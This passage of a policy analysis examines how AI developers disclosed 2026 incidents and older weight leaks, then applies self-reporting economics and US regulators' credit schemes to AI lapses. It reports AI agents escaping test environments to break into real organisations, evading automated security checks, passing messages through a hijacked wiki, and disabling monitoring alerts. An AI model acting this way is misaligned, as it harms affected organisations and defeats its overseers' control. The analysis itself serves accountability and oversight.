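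The public learned of the breach from the government on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

### One contractor and four developers

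Irregular is a security company that tests the hacking skills of AI models for several developers. Its test machines had an internet connection that the developers did not intend, so the models attacked real organisations as if they were targets in a closed exercise. OpenAI's model, for example, compromised a website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the incidents to May and reports that Irregular told the developers involved in late July. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, Meta confirmed one on 5 August, and OpenAI had acknowledged its own by 7 August. On 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

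In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, published on 7 August, Martin (2026) reported asking the contractor whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular said it was still investigating and could not go into details. According to Constantin, Irregular had already told Google by then. The public could not have known until September that the same faulty test environment had caused a fourth developer's breaches.

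Only a contractor that works for several developers is in a position to see the whole pattern. Developers could address this with contracts that require an outside tester to notify them within hours and allow it to tell an authority directly. Under such contracts, Irregular could have sent a single report in July covering every client.

### Which cause lies behind which OpenAI case

Because OpenAI appears in several of these stories, it is easy to mix them up. On 5 August Pardesi and Dey, in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, contrasted configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with an agent at OpenAI that had found its own way out. That is right for Hugging Face, but OpenAI was also one of Irregular's clients. Its known cases have four separate causes:

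- **Hugging Face:** agents in OpenAI's own test environment found unknown software flaws and escaped.
- **Irregular:** the contractor's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, so the model did not have to escape from anything.
- **Medicare:** an agent looking for information went beyond what the public pages offered. The published accounts connect this neither to the Hugging Face test nor to Irregular.
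- **A German wiki:** agents took over a dormant website and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI called this misalignment, which means that a model does something its builders do not want.

A developer needs to record the cause of a security lapse because different causes need different fixes; a better contract with Irregular, for example, would not have protected Medicare.

OpenAI was not the first to report the German wiki case either. Outside researchers found that its agents had used the site for two months in the spring and written about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after Reuters had established that the company's leadership had known for weeks. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Without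 that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires.

### Weights and internal secrets

Fewer cases of stolen weights and secrets are on record, and most are older. In late February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for download on a public forum. The Mistral leak of January 2024 also became public when the file appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed within days that a customer's employee had leaked it. Neither developer had to decide whether to reveal the loss, because the leaks were already public.

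In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. Executives told employees that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Their judgment may have been correct, but no authority had the chance to check it until The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, about 15 months after employees were told.

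The Google case became public through the courts. According to prosecutors, an engineer began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing software to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He first copied the text into a notes application, which helped him avoid detection. Google discovered uploads in December 2023, prosecutors announced charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The trade secrets he took concerned hardware and software and did not include model weights.

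In a more recent alleged case, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

None of the 2026 agent cases described here is a confirmed theft of weights, but this does not show that developers protect weights better than they contain agents. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim has its own records and strong reason to complain, but a stolen checkpoint may never become known unless whoever holds it publishes it, as happened with LLaMA and Mistral.

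The containment cases suggest how much time a thief might have. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led the company to them came on 19 July. In those 11 days, someone could copy a 2 TB checkpoint over an ordinary home connection, at about 2 megabytes a second. The agents' route may not have led to any model weights, and a separate alarm might have guarded the weights. But OpenAI took 11 days to notice a large group of busy agents, so it should not assume that it would quickly notice one careful person.

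### The delays side by side

The table puts the cases together. A dash marks a date that the published accounts described above do not give.

| Case | Who found it | Developer knew | Affected party told | Authorities told | Public knew | Delays in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI later linked its own alert to the breach | 20 July | 20 July | EU AI Office: – | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 to know, then 0 to tell the victim and 1 to tell the public |
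| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, looking back through old runs | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September, when Services Australia told the intelligence agency | 24 September, from the government | Up to 54 to know, then at least 29 to tell the victim and 43 until the public knew |
| Irregular's tests, around May 2026 | Irregular told the developers | Late July | – | – | Anthropic 30 July, Meta 5 August, OpenAI by 7 August, Google 18 September | Roughly 50 to 90 to know, then up to 9 (Anthropic) or about 50 to 60 (Google) until the public knew |
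| German wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Weeks before it confirmed the case | – | EU AI Office: – | Early September; OpenAI confirmed it on the 5th | Weeks from knowing to confirming |
| Google trade secrets, May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | December 2023 | Google was the victim | By January 2024 | March 2024, from prosecutors | About 560 from the first upload to discovery, then about 90 until the public knew |
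| Mistral weights, January 2024 | Internet users | Within days | Mistral was the victim | – | At once | A few until Mistral confirmed it |
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | – | By April 2023 | OpenAI was the victim | OpenAI did not tell the FBI | July 2024, from the press | About 450 from telling staff until the public knew |
| LLaMA weights, March 2023 | Internet users | Within days | Meta was the victim | – | At once | 0 |

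Developers tended to comment quickly when someone else had already made the event public, as with Hugging Face and the two leaks of weights, and more slowly when few outsiders knew. Anthropic is a partial exception because it disclosed its case within days of Irregular's notice, before the other three clients did. Eight cases are too few to prove much, and the table omits every lapse that a developer has kept secret.

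### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

California's was the only one of the three state laws on frontier AI in force in July 2026, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it applied to the breach. The breach injured nobody, so the only clause that could apply is the one about a model deceiving its developer, and that clause requires all of its conditions to be met.

They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, since OpenAI did not plan an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and fell far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address.

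Some later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans. This makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which a state lawyer could quote when arguing about the level of risk. But even if the law applied, California would have been entitled only to a short statement by 4 August, and OpenAI had published more than that by 21 July.

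European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. Herbosch holds that it did, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably fell outside the Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

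But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved, and OpenAI was selling a version of it at the time. Agents running on it ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. If the duty applies to any model on the market, the model's involvement may be enough to trigger it, although OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special configuration with reduced safeguards. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing.

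Mondaq points out that whether an incident is "serious" under the Act depends on its consequences, which investigators were still assessing in July. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice. If the Code covered this breach, the first report was due five days after 20 July. Küsters wants the Commission to explain how developers should report incidents that occur before a model is released.

General breach laws require the victim to report a breach. If the agents had taken Europeans' personal data that Hugging Face controlled, Hugging Face would have had to report it, whoever the attacker was. But victims can only report breaches they know about. Services Australia didn't know about its breach for 12 weeks, so even under a similar duty it couldn't have reported it until OpenAI emailed.

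Because developers had no clear duty to report, US officials turned to slower methods. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Such demands can produce far more detail than a short statutory notice, but officials can make them only after learning of the incident some other way.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific voluntary promise among the cases here. After the wiki story broke, it said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour, PYMNTS reported. On 16 September it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to press coverage quoted in an Australian official's email, OpenAI would publish incidents ready for disclosure within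 six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

OpenAI's disclosure in the Medicare case would have missed both limits. If the count had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the breach, the 12 business days would have ended on 28 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 13 days later. The framework did not exist in August, so OpenAI did not break a commitment. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready for disclosure, and the Medicare case shows how wanting to complete an investigation can delay that decision.

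The framework also covers only misalignment, so it would not apply if someone copied a model's weights or an engineer left them in an open folder. The firmest commitment covering theft is the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories report to the AI Office in confidence, so the public usually cannot tell whether they met the five-day deadline.

Earlier safety policies dealt more with dangerous capabilities than with failures. The Anthropic policy in force in 2025 promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's second security level. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither commitment would necessarily have covered the Irregular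 cases, where the fault was in a contractor's test environment.

OpenAI has also promised to change how it handles warnings internally. Under a plan in its technical report, certain warning signs, such as an agent trying to get past its boundaries or coordinating with agents in other runs, would have to go to more senior staff. The plan would also specify who can stop an evaluation and who tells affected parties. Such a plan might well have changed the decision of 27 June. However, the report sets no deadline for telling affected parties and says only that the company would coordinate such notices "where appropriate".

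In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that monitors its models. This is the best sign so far that voluntary reporting can work. The incident affected no outside party, so no victim was likely to reveal it. OpenAI also published while admitting that it had no satisfying explanation yet, which it had failed to do for Services Australia in August.

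## Penalties and credit that make honest reporting worthwhile

OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about the agents that switched off its alerts. A company in that position has to compare the cost of a report with the risk of staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, reduced this comparison to a short formula. Call the fine for a party that reports *r*, the fine for one that the authority catches *s*, and the chance of catching it *p*. A party that only wants to keep its costs down will report if

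*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the fine for silence is $10 million and the authority catches one offender in five, silence costs $2 million on average. The company will therefore report if reporting costs no more than $2 million.

### What tips a company towards silence

Besides paying fines, a company may lose customers when they hear of a lapse. Suppose reporting a lapse brings a fine of $1 million and $3 million in lost business, or $4 million in total. If the company hides the lapse and somebody exposes it, the fine is $10 million and the lost business $15 million, or $25 million in total. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, hiding the lapse costs $5 million on average, so the company reports it, but with a 10 percent chance, hiding it costs only $2.5 million, so the company doesn't report it.

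An authority could try several ways to get the report even when the chance of exposure is 10 percent. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| What the authority does | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 3 = 4 | 10% of 25 = 2.5 | Hide |
| Waives the fine for companies that report | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2.5 | Hide |
| Keeps reports confidential, so that no customers leave | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2.5 | Report |
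| Raises the fine for silence from 10 to 30 | 4 | 10% of 45 = 4.5 | Report |
| Doubles the chance of exposure, for example through audits | 4 | 20% of 25 = 5 | Report |

Waiving the fine fails here because the business lost by reporting still costs the company more than silence. Confidentiality works much better, since it lowers the minimum chance of exposure at which the company comes forward from 16 percent (4 divided by 25) to 4 percent.

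The company has to guess the chance of exposure, and it may guess too low because the chance in any one year is small. A 5 percent chance each year adds up to about 23 percent over five years, which would make hiding the lapse cost more than reporting it. A manager who expects to change jobs next year may count only the first year's 5 percent.

Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits of self-reporting for society. The authority doesn't have to search for parties that come forward, and those parties pay a modest, certain sum instead of risking a large one. Some people will still stay silent because they underestimate the penalty, don't know they have broken a rule, or know they are unlikely to be caught. But Kaplow and Shavell thought that authorities often offered too small a discount for reporting. If the authority catches one offender in ten, the fine for an offender who reports should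 be no more than a tenth of the fine for one who is caught.

They also noted that an authority spends money processing every report, so reports of the least harmful acts may not be worth having. This supports recording minor lapses only in the company's log.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

In Kaplow and Shavell's main model, everyone knows what they have done. But a developer with thousands of storage folders doesn't know which ones are open to the wrong people, and it can decide how hard to search. If a search mainly produces evidence against the developer, the developer may not search at all.

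Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analysed this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes, and proposed making the fine depend on how much effort the company had put into monitoring its staff. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) extended the idea to companies that don't know whether they are complying with complicated rules. It describes how the brewer Coors discovered, in a costly review of its Colorado operations, that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors disclosed, although the state would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation.

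The invented company could face the same problem. Suppose a search that would uncover the lapse costs $0.5 million and reporting it publicly costs $4 million, for a total of $4.5 million. If the company doesn't search, it has no internal documents that could reveal the lapse, so the chance of exposure is 10 percent. If the lapse is exposed, the fine is only $5 million because the company can truthfully say it didn't know, but the lost business is still $15 million. Not searching therefore costs $2 million on average, which is $2.5 million less than searching and reporting. If reports were confidential, searching and reporting would cost $1.5 million, so the company would search because that is less than the $2 million average cost of not searching.

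Pfaff and Sanchirico assumed a polluter that doesn't care about the harm it causes. An AI developer has more reason to search for security lapses, because a thief could take model weights it spent a great deal of money to make. But it will still search less than the public would want, because most of the harm would fall on other people if the thief used the model to attack hospitals, for example.

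Ideally, an authority would fine companies less if they had searched properly for their own lapses, but it usually can't see how hard they searched. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested three indirect signs of that effort.

The least obvious factor is how the authority discovers the violation. In the paper's example, the authority catches 30 percent of the companies that investigated themselves and 15 percent of those that didn't. When it catches a company that investigated, it finds a revealing internal document 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. It should therefore charge much less when it finds such a document, because the document suggests that the company had been looking. The fine without a document is eight times the harm. The paper gives the fine with a document as one-third of the harm, but the calculation works only at four-thirds. At that figure, both kinds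 of company face an expected fine equal to the harm, so investigating no longer puts a company at a disadvantage.

Prosecutors normally treat such documents as proof that the company knew. If the proposal were applied to AI developers, dated records of past permission checks would instead count in a company's favour, even when they help to prove a lapse. A company could write such records for show, so an authority would have to verify that the checks took place.

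A company's own disclosure is another sign that it has checked for violations, since it can't truthfully report what it hasn't looked for. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report lesser violations to divert attention from a serious one. Their third proposal is to charge extra for any violation that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. For example, closing an open folder takes minutes, so a company that leaves one open for a year has almost certainly not checked.

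Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommended combining liability for every offence by a company's staff with liability for neglecting duties such as monitoring. The first kind alone gives a company good reason to prevent offences but less reason to uncover and report them. Under the second kind alone, a company will monitor, but it escapes the full cost of the harm its business causes. They therefore favoured high penalties with reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report, though a company that did all three would still pay a substantial amount. They rejected cash rewards for reporting, partly because a company could encourage an offence, profit from it, and then collect the reward.

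### How three US regulators give credit

The NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) all reduce or waive penalties for firms that deal with their own failures. The table lists the usual terms.

| | What the firm can gain | What it has to do | What normally rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, minor violations | A "non-cited violation", which inspectors record without a formal notice | Enter the problem in its corrective action programme and fix it within a reasonable time | Wilful violations; repeats that an inspector finds after an inadequate fix |
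| EPA Audit Policy | No gravity-based fine, or 75 percent off if it found the problem without a systematic search | Disclose promptly, fix the problem within 60 days, prevent a repeat and cooperate | Serious harm; repeated violations; violations that the government or a third party found first |
| FAA Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | A letter of correction instead of a fine | Report before the FAA finds out, stop the violation at once and agree a lasting fix | Deliberate violations; conduct suggesting that the firm isn't fit to hold its certificate |

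Under the NRC's Enforcement Policy, a nuclear plant with a sound corrective action programme can receive a non-cited violation even if an inspector found the problem. Licensees without such a programme can receive one only if they found the problem themselves. The NRC gives plants credit mainly for fixing minor problems, which avoids many disputes about who noticed them first.

For more serious violations, the NRC considers who found the problem and how the licensee responded. A licensee generally pays nothing if it had no other serious case in the past two years or two inspections, didn't commit the violation wilfully, and corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. Otherwise, it pays nothing if it deserves credit for both finding and correcting the violation, the standard fine if it deserves credit for only one, and twice the standard fine if it deserves neither. Officials can raise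 or lower the resulting penalty. At operating reactors, they grade most findings by significance and respond with extra inspections instead of fines, but they can still fine a licensee for failing to report.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a later article by Pfaff and Sanchirico, explains that the EPA's policy reduces the part of a fine based on the gravity of the violation but not the part that recovers what the firm gained from it. Suppose a developer saved $2 million by not buying a monitoring system, and the gravity of the lapse would normally add $5 million to the fine. Under the EPA's approach, an honest developer would pay $2 million instead of $7 million, so it would still gain nothing from having delayed the purchase.

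The EPA's original 1995 policy gave firms 10 days after discovering a violation to disclose it, and a revision in 2000 extended the deadline to 21 days. The policy excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, on the grounds that such monitoring isn't voluntary. Copying this condition into a law for AI developers could be a serious mistake. If the law required every developer to check permissions and keep a log, lapses found that way would earn no credit, and developers would again have a reason to check carelessly.

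The FAA's programme is for airlines, manufacturers and other firms, and is separate from the confidential reporting system for individual pilots and mechanics. After first notifying the FAA, a firm normally has ten working days to submit a written account. The FAA can reopen the case if the firm doesn't carry out the agreed fix. The credit therefore depends on later work, as it does when a power company receives a compliance exception.

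### Do firms that report behave better?

Most of the evidence comes from the EPA's Audit Policy. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied firms that had voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. The firms' legal compliance and environmental performance improved afterwards, which suggests that regulators were justified in shifting their enforcement effort away from them.

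An earlier version of the study from 2008 is less encouraging. Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. But the evidence was strong only for plants with clean records, and they found none for plants with a history of problems. If the same holds for AI developers, an authority should be slow to reduce inspections of a company merely because it has started reporting. Firms also choose whether to disclose, so some that improved may already have decided to do better.

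Other studies of environmental policing reached different results. Stafford (2005) found that federal and state audit policies had improved compliance among hazardous waste facilities. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied hazardous waste producers in Michigan and found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance. Both findings could be true, because the first study looked at government policies and the second at the audits themselves.

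The evidence is also mixed on whether the threat of enforcement leads firms to disclose violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a study of how firms used the Audit Policy, found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced certain enforcement measures or if disclosed violations received immunity. The formula predicts both effects, since enforcement makes silence look riskier and immunity reduces the penalty for reporting. However, a case-control study of companies that used the policy and companies that did not found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased its use. Large companies used it more than small ones, perhaps because they had more staff to run audits.

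The policy's record is weakest in what firms chose to disclose. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, more than 90 percent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that they were typically minor compared with the violations the EPA uncovered through its ordinary enforcement. Firms may have used these "red herrings" to look cooperative while they hid worse problems. A missing form may also be easier to find than an illegal discharge, or serious harm may have made some violations ineligible. In any of these cases, an authority that relies on the number of reports it receives will overestimate how much it knows about violations.

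The best-known evidence on cyber-attacks comes from share prices. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, but by only about 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks. The paper concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that they disclose an attack once investors already believe there is roughly a 40 percent chance that one has happened.

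The larger fall could partly be a punishment for secrecy, in which case honest companies have less to fear than the comparison suggests. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has revealed yet. Even so, the 40 percent estimate fits AI developers' tendency to comment sooner on events that were already public.

### Companies with no licence to lose

A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and an airline needs a certificate to fly. Regulators rarely revoke either, but a firm that lies to them risks its whole business. In the United States, a frontier developer doesn't face this risk because it doesn't need a licence to train or sell a model. The European Union comes closer, because the AI Office could order a company to stop selling a model until it complies.

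The chance of exposure is also less certain. Stolen model weights may never reappear, so a developer might reasonably put that chance at 1 percent. With the invented costs, a public report would then be cheaper only if exposure cost at least $400 million in fines and lost business.

For a large developer, lost business may outweigh any likely fine. If the lost business in the example were 100 times larger, a public report would cost $300 million in customers and investment, and exposure would cost $1.5 billion. With the fines still at $1 million and $10 million, the company would report if the chance of exposure were about 20 percent or more. Abolishing both fines would barely change that threshold.

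Confidentiality would make the company much more willing to report. If the authority could guarantee it, the company would report even if it thought the lapse had less than a 0.1 percent chance of being exposed otherwise. More realistically, the company would fear a leak. If it saw a 5 percent chance that its confidential report would become public, the expected cost of reporting would be $16 million, and it would report if it put the chance of exposure without a report at about 1 percent or higher. Even one leak could therefore deter many later reports by making companies expect more leaks.

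#### Fines for silence

California's maximum fine of $1 million would add little to the original example. A company that reports would pay no fine but would lose $3 million in business, while one that hides would risk $16 million. It would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was at least 19 percent, and almost all of its incentive to report would come from its customers. The European maximum is a stronger deterrent. A possible fine of €600 million, for instance, costs €6 million on average even if the chance of exposure is only 1 percent.

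Moran's federal bill sets a penalty of up to $2 million a day, so a company that hid a reportable theft for 100 days after the deadline could in theory owe $200 million. That gives companies a strong reason to report on time, but one that is already 100 days late would have a strong reason never to report. To avoid this, the authority could cap the fine for companies that come forward late, at a level well above the cost of a timely report and well below the fine for companies it catches.

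Penalties can also fall on individuals. After hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, the company paid them $100,000 and didn't disclose the breach for about a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the US states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Personal liability matters because, as Arlen and Kraakman note, managers carry much of the burden of policing a company but don't directly pay its fines. But a security chief who fears prison may ask staff to stop putting bad news in writing.

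Very heavy penalties for the company can have a similar effect. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties against a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring within it, and cite the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of the damage a conviction can do. An employee who thinks that one finding could close the company may well not write it down. The lack of a licence is therefore not purely a disadvantage, although the fines that replace it need to be much larger than California's.

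#### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that certain conduct won't lead to punishment. Moran's bill includes one for developers' reports. This promise protects developers from being fined for reporting, but it doesn't by itself stop customers from leaving or shareholders from suing.

Protecting more than the report itself could do harm. By 2000, 21 US states had given companies some form of privilege over their environmental audits, which kept the documents out of court, and some also offered immunity. Arlen and Kraakman judged that these privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. For AI developers, it would be safer to protect only the report and let the authority use access records and other evidence that existed before it, so that a company could not make a damaging fact unusable by reporting it.

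Safe harbours can also protect outsiders who look for flaws. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that safe harbours for third-party evaluators would increase transparency. They would raise the chance of exposure in the formula, because a researcher who finds a developer's files on an open server could say so without fear of a lawsuit.

#### Government contracts

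Mitch and colleagues describe a regime in which the federal government buys AI only from developers it has authorised, and can suspend or revoke that authorisation. For a developer with large federal contracts, authorisation would be the nearest thing to a licence. But the regime would cover only companies that want government business, and some might give up that business if the security requirements were too strict.

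If a developer with federal contracts could lose its authorisation over any lapse it reported, the penalty for honesty would be harsher than any fine. A better contract clause would end the contract for concealment and require a corrective plan for a lapse that the company reported itself. Contractors that knowingly make false claims about their security may also face a suit under the False Claims Act, and an insider who brings the case can receive part of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to expose what their company has hidden.

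#### Insurance

An insurer could make prompt notice a condition of payment, as insurers commonly do. Suppose a policy would pay $5 million towards the cost of an investigation, but only if the company notified the insurer within three days. A company that stayed silent would lose the $5 million after three days, whether or not anyone exposed the lapse. An insurer could also charge a developer less for keeping a good log.

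Insurance is probably the weakest of these incentives for now. Insurers set prices from past losses, and very few thefts of model weights are known. The richest developers can pay for an investigation without insurance. Notifying an insurer also does not notify an authority, so the law or the insurance policy would have to link the two.

### The engineer's choice

The first person to see a lapse is usually an employee, who weighs the personal consequences of reporting it. Kaplow and Shavell point out that employers can treat staff who admit a fault more leniently than those they catch. An engineer who left a folder of model weights open might expect a bad performance review for admitting it and dismissal if caught hiding it. If nobody checks folders, keeping quiet could still seem safer.

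A company can remove nearly all the personal risk of admitting a mistake by promising not to discipline anyone who reports an honest one within a day. The promise shouldn't cover someone who copied weights deliberately or ignored repeated warnings. The company also has to keep it when the mistake is embarrassing, because colleagues will notice what happens to the first person who relies on it. Bonuses can also undermine the promise, because a manager whose bonus falls with every log entry will want fewer entries, regardless of the written policy.

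### A possible scale of credit

An authority could combine these ideas in one scale of fines. The version below is invented and leaves the size of the standard fine open, since that should depend on the company's revenue and how serious the lapse was.

| How the lapse came to light | Fine |
|---|---|
| The company found it, met the deadline for logging or reporting it, and fixed it | None, or a tenth of the standard fine if weights left the company |
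| The company found it and met the deadline, but the fix was late or poor | Half the standard fine |
| An outsider found it, and dated records show that the company had been searching for such faults | The standard fine |
| An outsider found it, and the company has no such records | Twice the standard fine |
| The company knew, missed the deadline and came forward later | Three times the standard fine |
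| The company knew and stayed silent until an outsider exposed it | At least ten times the standard fine |

The authority would not reduce penalties for wilful lapses or for repeat lapses whose cause the company had failed to fix. It would also recover any money the company saved by neglecting its security, as the EPA does. If the chance of exposure proved very low, the authority would have to raise the penalty in the last row further or make reporting less burdensome in other ways.

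### Does credit excuse negligence?

A company that leaves its weights open to thousands of people has been careless, even if it reports the lapse. In 1996 the legal scholar David Dana argued against immunity for environmental violations that companies find in their own audits, saying it would weaken their incentive to prevent and fix them.

With the invented numbers, a company that plans to hide its lapses expects each one to cost $2.5 million if the chance of exposure is 10 percent. If the authority keeps reports confidential and fines the company $1 million per reported lapse, the company will report its lapses, but each one will cost it $1.5 million less, so it will have less reason to prevent the next one.

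Kaplow and Shavell reply that the authority can set the fine for reporting equal to the expected cost of silence, here $2.5 million, or slightly less to make sure the company reports. The company would then have as much reason to prevent lapses as before, and the authority would learn about them. But a higher fine for reporting also makes it more attractive not to look for lapses. The authority has to offset this by fining companies much more for faults that a reasonable search would have found, which is why the scale above doubles the fine when there are no records of a search.

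Guerrero and Innes found evidence for giving limited protection to companies that audit themselves. They compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when states adopted different protections for these companies. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently because companies audited more. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. The results for privilege are more favourable than Arlen and Kraakman's analysis would suggest, but both papers count against a complete amnesty.

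Officials can also grant credit too easily. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on dozens of Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying the planes for several days before inspecting them. Two inspectors raised the alarm, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year. The disclosure programme's rules already required a firm to stop the violation at once, so the fault lay in how the supervisor applied them. A regulator of AI developers could guard against this by having a second official, with no regular dealings with the company, confirm that the security lapse has been fixed before anyone waives a fine.

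## Checking whether the log is complete

In the Southwest case, two inspectors knew enough to object. An outsider reading a company's event log usually has no such help. A log with three entries could come from a company with excellent security, from one that doesn't look for lapses, or from one that finds them and leaves them out. To tell these companies apart, the reader needs evidence that was not selected by the company.

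### Two failures at nuclear plants

In March 2007 an insider warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping in the "ready room", where they waited between patrols. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, and dropped it when Exelon replied that it had found no evidence. Kerry Beal, a guard, had meanwhile complained to his supervisors at Wackenhut, the security contractor, who told him to be a team player. He filmed his colleagues asleep. The video reached WCBS, a New York television station, which contacted the NRC in September.

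The warning was a complaint specific enough that an inspector could have checked it by walking into the room unannounced at night, but the NRC relied on the company that may have been keeping quiet about the problem. Exelon later dropped Wackenhut and employed its guards directly. The NRC fined Exelon, asked the operators of every plant how they kept their guards alert, and reviewed its own handling of complaints.

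Records at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio contained evidence of a problem, but some of them were wrong. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The previous autumn, the NRC had wanted plants at high risk of such leaks to inspect their lids by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, persuaded it to wait until February, partly by overstating how thoroughly staff had inspected the lid in earlier years. A work record from 2000 also described the lid's cleaning as complete, although acid deposits remained.

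Other records contained signs of the problem. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Rust and acid were also clogging the filters in the radiation monitors so fast that staff had to change them every other day instead of about once a month. Each filter change was a small maintenance job, and nobody connected the changes with the photographs.

The plant stayed shut for two years, and FirstEnergy later admitted that its staff had made false statements to the NRC. The NRC ordered similar plants to inspect their lids. Its inspectors also began skimming new entries in each plant's corrective action programme daily and reviewing them for trends twice a year.

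### What audits found behind self-attestation

For years the US Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own compliance with 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general visited a small sample of them and found weak passwords, known but unrepaired software flaws, and missing checks on who could see sensitive files. Some contractors were not consistently documenting and tracking security incidents, so a short incident list from one of them would have been weak evidence that it had few incidents. The department's contracting offices had not checked whether the contractors met the requirements.

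Hospitals and health insurers must assess the risks to their own electronic records. When the federal health privacy office audited a sample in 2016 and 2017, only 14 percent of those it checked on this duty had substantially met it. Most of those it checked on breach notices had told patients on time. This difference is unsurprising, since patients notice a late letter but cannot see that a risk analysis is missing.

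An audit can also be too narrow. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that these audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. A hospital could have passed one with serious faults in the other 172.

### Eight hundred violations and one incident

US power companies report many of their own violations but almost no attacks. In 2025 there were more than 800 violations of the five most-reported cyber and physical security standards, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). That year NERC received one report under its rule on cyber security incidents, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

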